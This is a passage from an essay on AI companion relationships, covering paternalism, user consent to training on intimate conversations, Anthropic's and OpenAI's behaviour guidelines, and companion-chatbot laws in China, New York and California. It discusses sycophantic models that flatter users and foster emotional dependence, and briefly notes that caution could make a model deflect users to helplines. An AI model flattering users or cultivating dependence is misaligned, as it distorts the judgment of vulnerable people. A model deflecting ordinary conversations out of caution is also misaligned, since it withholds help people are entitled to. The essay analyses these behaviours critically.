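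Outside rules would address the conflict of interest that remains. A company earns money from users who come back, so it has a reason to tolerate attachment even when it isn't good for them. But a regulator knows even less about Nadia's life than the company does. Replika's change followed a regulator's concerns about minors in Italy, yet adult subscribers elsewhere also lost the feature, and negative posts rose more after that change than after GPT-5. In *“Death” of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) expect protective regulation to cause more such endings, and write that no platform has deliberately designed how these relationships should end. A rule that restricts a companion's behaviour could also require notice and a transition period.

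No group has a good claim to decide everything. Attached users are best placed to say what they would lose. The argument from equality is strongest when one person's ratings affect another person's model. Because developers are liable, they have a reason to refuse harmful behaviour no matter who wants it. Outside rules are most useful when a company's revenue depends on the decision.

### The charge of paternalism

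Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for their own good. One protester in Lai's study compared OpenAI to a "tyrant parent" who takes away the plate and tells the child what it wants. Another wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to."

Research on sycophancy partly supports this complaint. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) studied 3,600 Reddit posts and about 140,000 comments from July to December 2025. People facing trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought and valued affirming replies, so the researchers argue that removing sycophancy altogether may be a mistake. Other users in the same discussions feared that isolated people were the most likely to become dependent on such replies. The study relies on what people wrote, so it can't show whether affirmation helped them.

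A developer can reply that declining to agree with Nadia doesn't stop her from believing or doing anything. A friend who won't call her former partner a monster isn't treating her like a child. When her ratings help train the model everyone uses, discounting them also protects other people, which isn't paternalism. The developer might add that months of the model agreeing with her have shaped what she now wants.

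A company could use that last point to dismiss any preference it found inconvenient. The point should count only if there is evidence that doesn't depend on the company's opinion of the user, such as a change in what she says after some weeks away from the assistant.

The reply also justifies making a model warm but unwilling to endorse a one-sided story, but it doesn't justify switching a user who chose GPT-4o to a different model in the middle of an emotional conversation, unless the company tells her clearly when it happens. Nor can a company just tell unhappy users to go elsewhere. Lai found that many saw their companion as inseparable from GPT-4o, so they had nowhere to take it.

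### Consent to the use of intimate conversations

When a user rates a reply, OpenAI and Anthropic can train on the whole conversation, but a thumbs up is a poor way to get permission for that. Someone talking about her breakup may tap it to show that she liked a reply, without realising that she is also letting the company train on everything she said.

A better process would separate rating a conversation from agreeing to let the company train on it. The company could accept her rating at once, then ask on another day for permission to train, show her what it would use, and keep her service the same if she refuses. It should also warn her that she can't take the conversation back once a model has trained on it.

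Even ideal consent from Nadia has limits. Her conversation describes her former partner, who hasn't agreed to anything. Removing names helps protect him, but a detailed story can still identify someone. Her consent also settles only whether a company may use the conversation, and the question of what the model should learn from it remains open. For example, she can't agree on her neighbour's behalf to a model that has learned from her words to take the user's side.

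### What companies say they aim for

In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh people's long-term wellbeing as well as their immediate wishes. Under the constitution, Claude should not be sycophantic or encourage reliance that isn't in a person's interest, but reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. When someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it cares about their having other sources of support.

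For Nadia, this would mean comforting her tonight and also asking whether she has called her sister. The weak point is the phrase "on reflection", because a user may sincerely endorse her dependence on the model after it has shaped her judgment.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* sets out intended behaviour and a chain of command for conflicting instructions. An early version, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a grown up mode*, called for models to act as a "firm sounding board" and not as a sponge that gives out praise. The October 2025 *Model Spec* also discourages language that could add to a user's isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record an update on 18 August 2026 that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and which relational interactions suit teenagers.

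The two documents give largely the same guidance about Nadia. Under both, the model should not flatter her and should support her ties to other people. They differ more in approach. Anthropic's mostly explains what caring about a user involves, while OpenAI's relies more on explicit rules and worked examples. OpenAI's also lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm as a goal. That goal is legitimate, but it could lead the model to cautiously refer a user to a helpline instead of having the conversation the user needs.

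A developer's stated aims are only partial evidence of how its models behave. OpenAI reports that GPT-4o scored 72% on tests of compliance with the Model Spec, the company's own standard for model behaviour, compared with 82% for GPT-5 Instant and 84% for GPT-5.3 Instant. GPT-4o's lower score is a better argument for replacing it than its low usage. But the scores cover all kinds of behaviour, so they don't show how much of the gap concerned flattery or dependence.

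Neither company's document states how much weight users' ratings carry in training, or whether ratings from emotional conversations count differently. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the Spec changes partly in response to public feedback, so users can also influence the text itself. This route is more open than a thumbs up because a written objection has to give a reason, and other people can answer it.

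### What the law requires

Of the three sets of rules that deal directly with human-like AI companions, only China's would limit training on users' conversations. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued these rules as a draft for comment in December 2025, and the binding version could differ. Under the draft, a provider would need a user's separate consent before training on their interaction data or sensitive personal information, unless other laws allowed it. The draft would also prohibit providers from making dependence or the replacement of human contact a design goal. Providers would have to let users delete their chat history, remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use, and give notice before withdrawing a feature.

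New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting and responding to signs of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Operators must also tell users they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and at least every three hours if it continues. The law defines a companion partly by its ability to retain information from earlier sessions but doesn't limit what the system may retain.

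California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is AI wherever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and to publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An earlier version of the bill would have restricted rewards designed to keep people engaged, but lawmakers dropped that clause.

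| Route from user to model | China's draft | New York | California |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | Right to delete chat history | Part of the definition, with no limit on use | No limit |
| Personal reward model or adapter | Separate consent, if fitting it counts as training | No limit | No limit |
| Pooled ratings | Separate consent to train on the conversation | No limit | No limit |
| Release tests | Indirectly, through the ban on dependence as a design goal | No limit | No limit |

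The consent rule in China's draft would give Nadia control over her own conversations, but it wouldn't stop a company from training on agreeable replies that other users had consented to share. It also wouldn't clearly cover A/B tests, which don't train on what users wrote. In New York and California, a company could display every required notice, refer people in crisis to help, and still train its next model on which replies Nadia liked.
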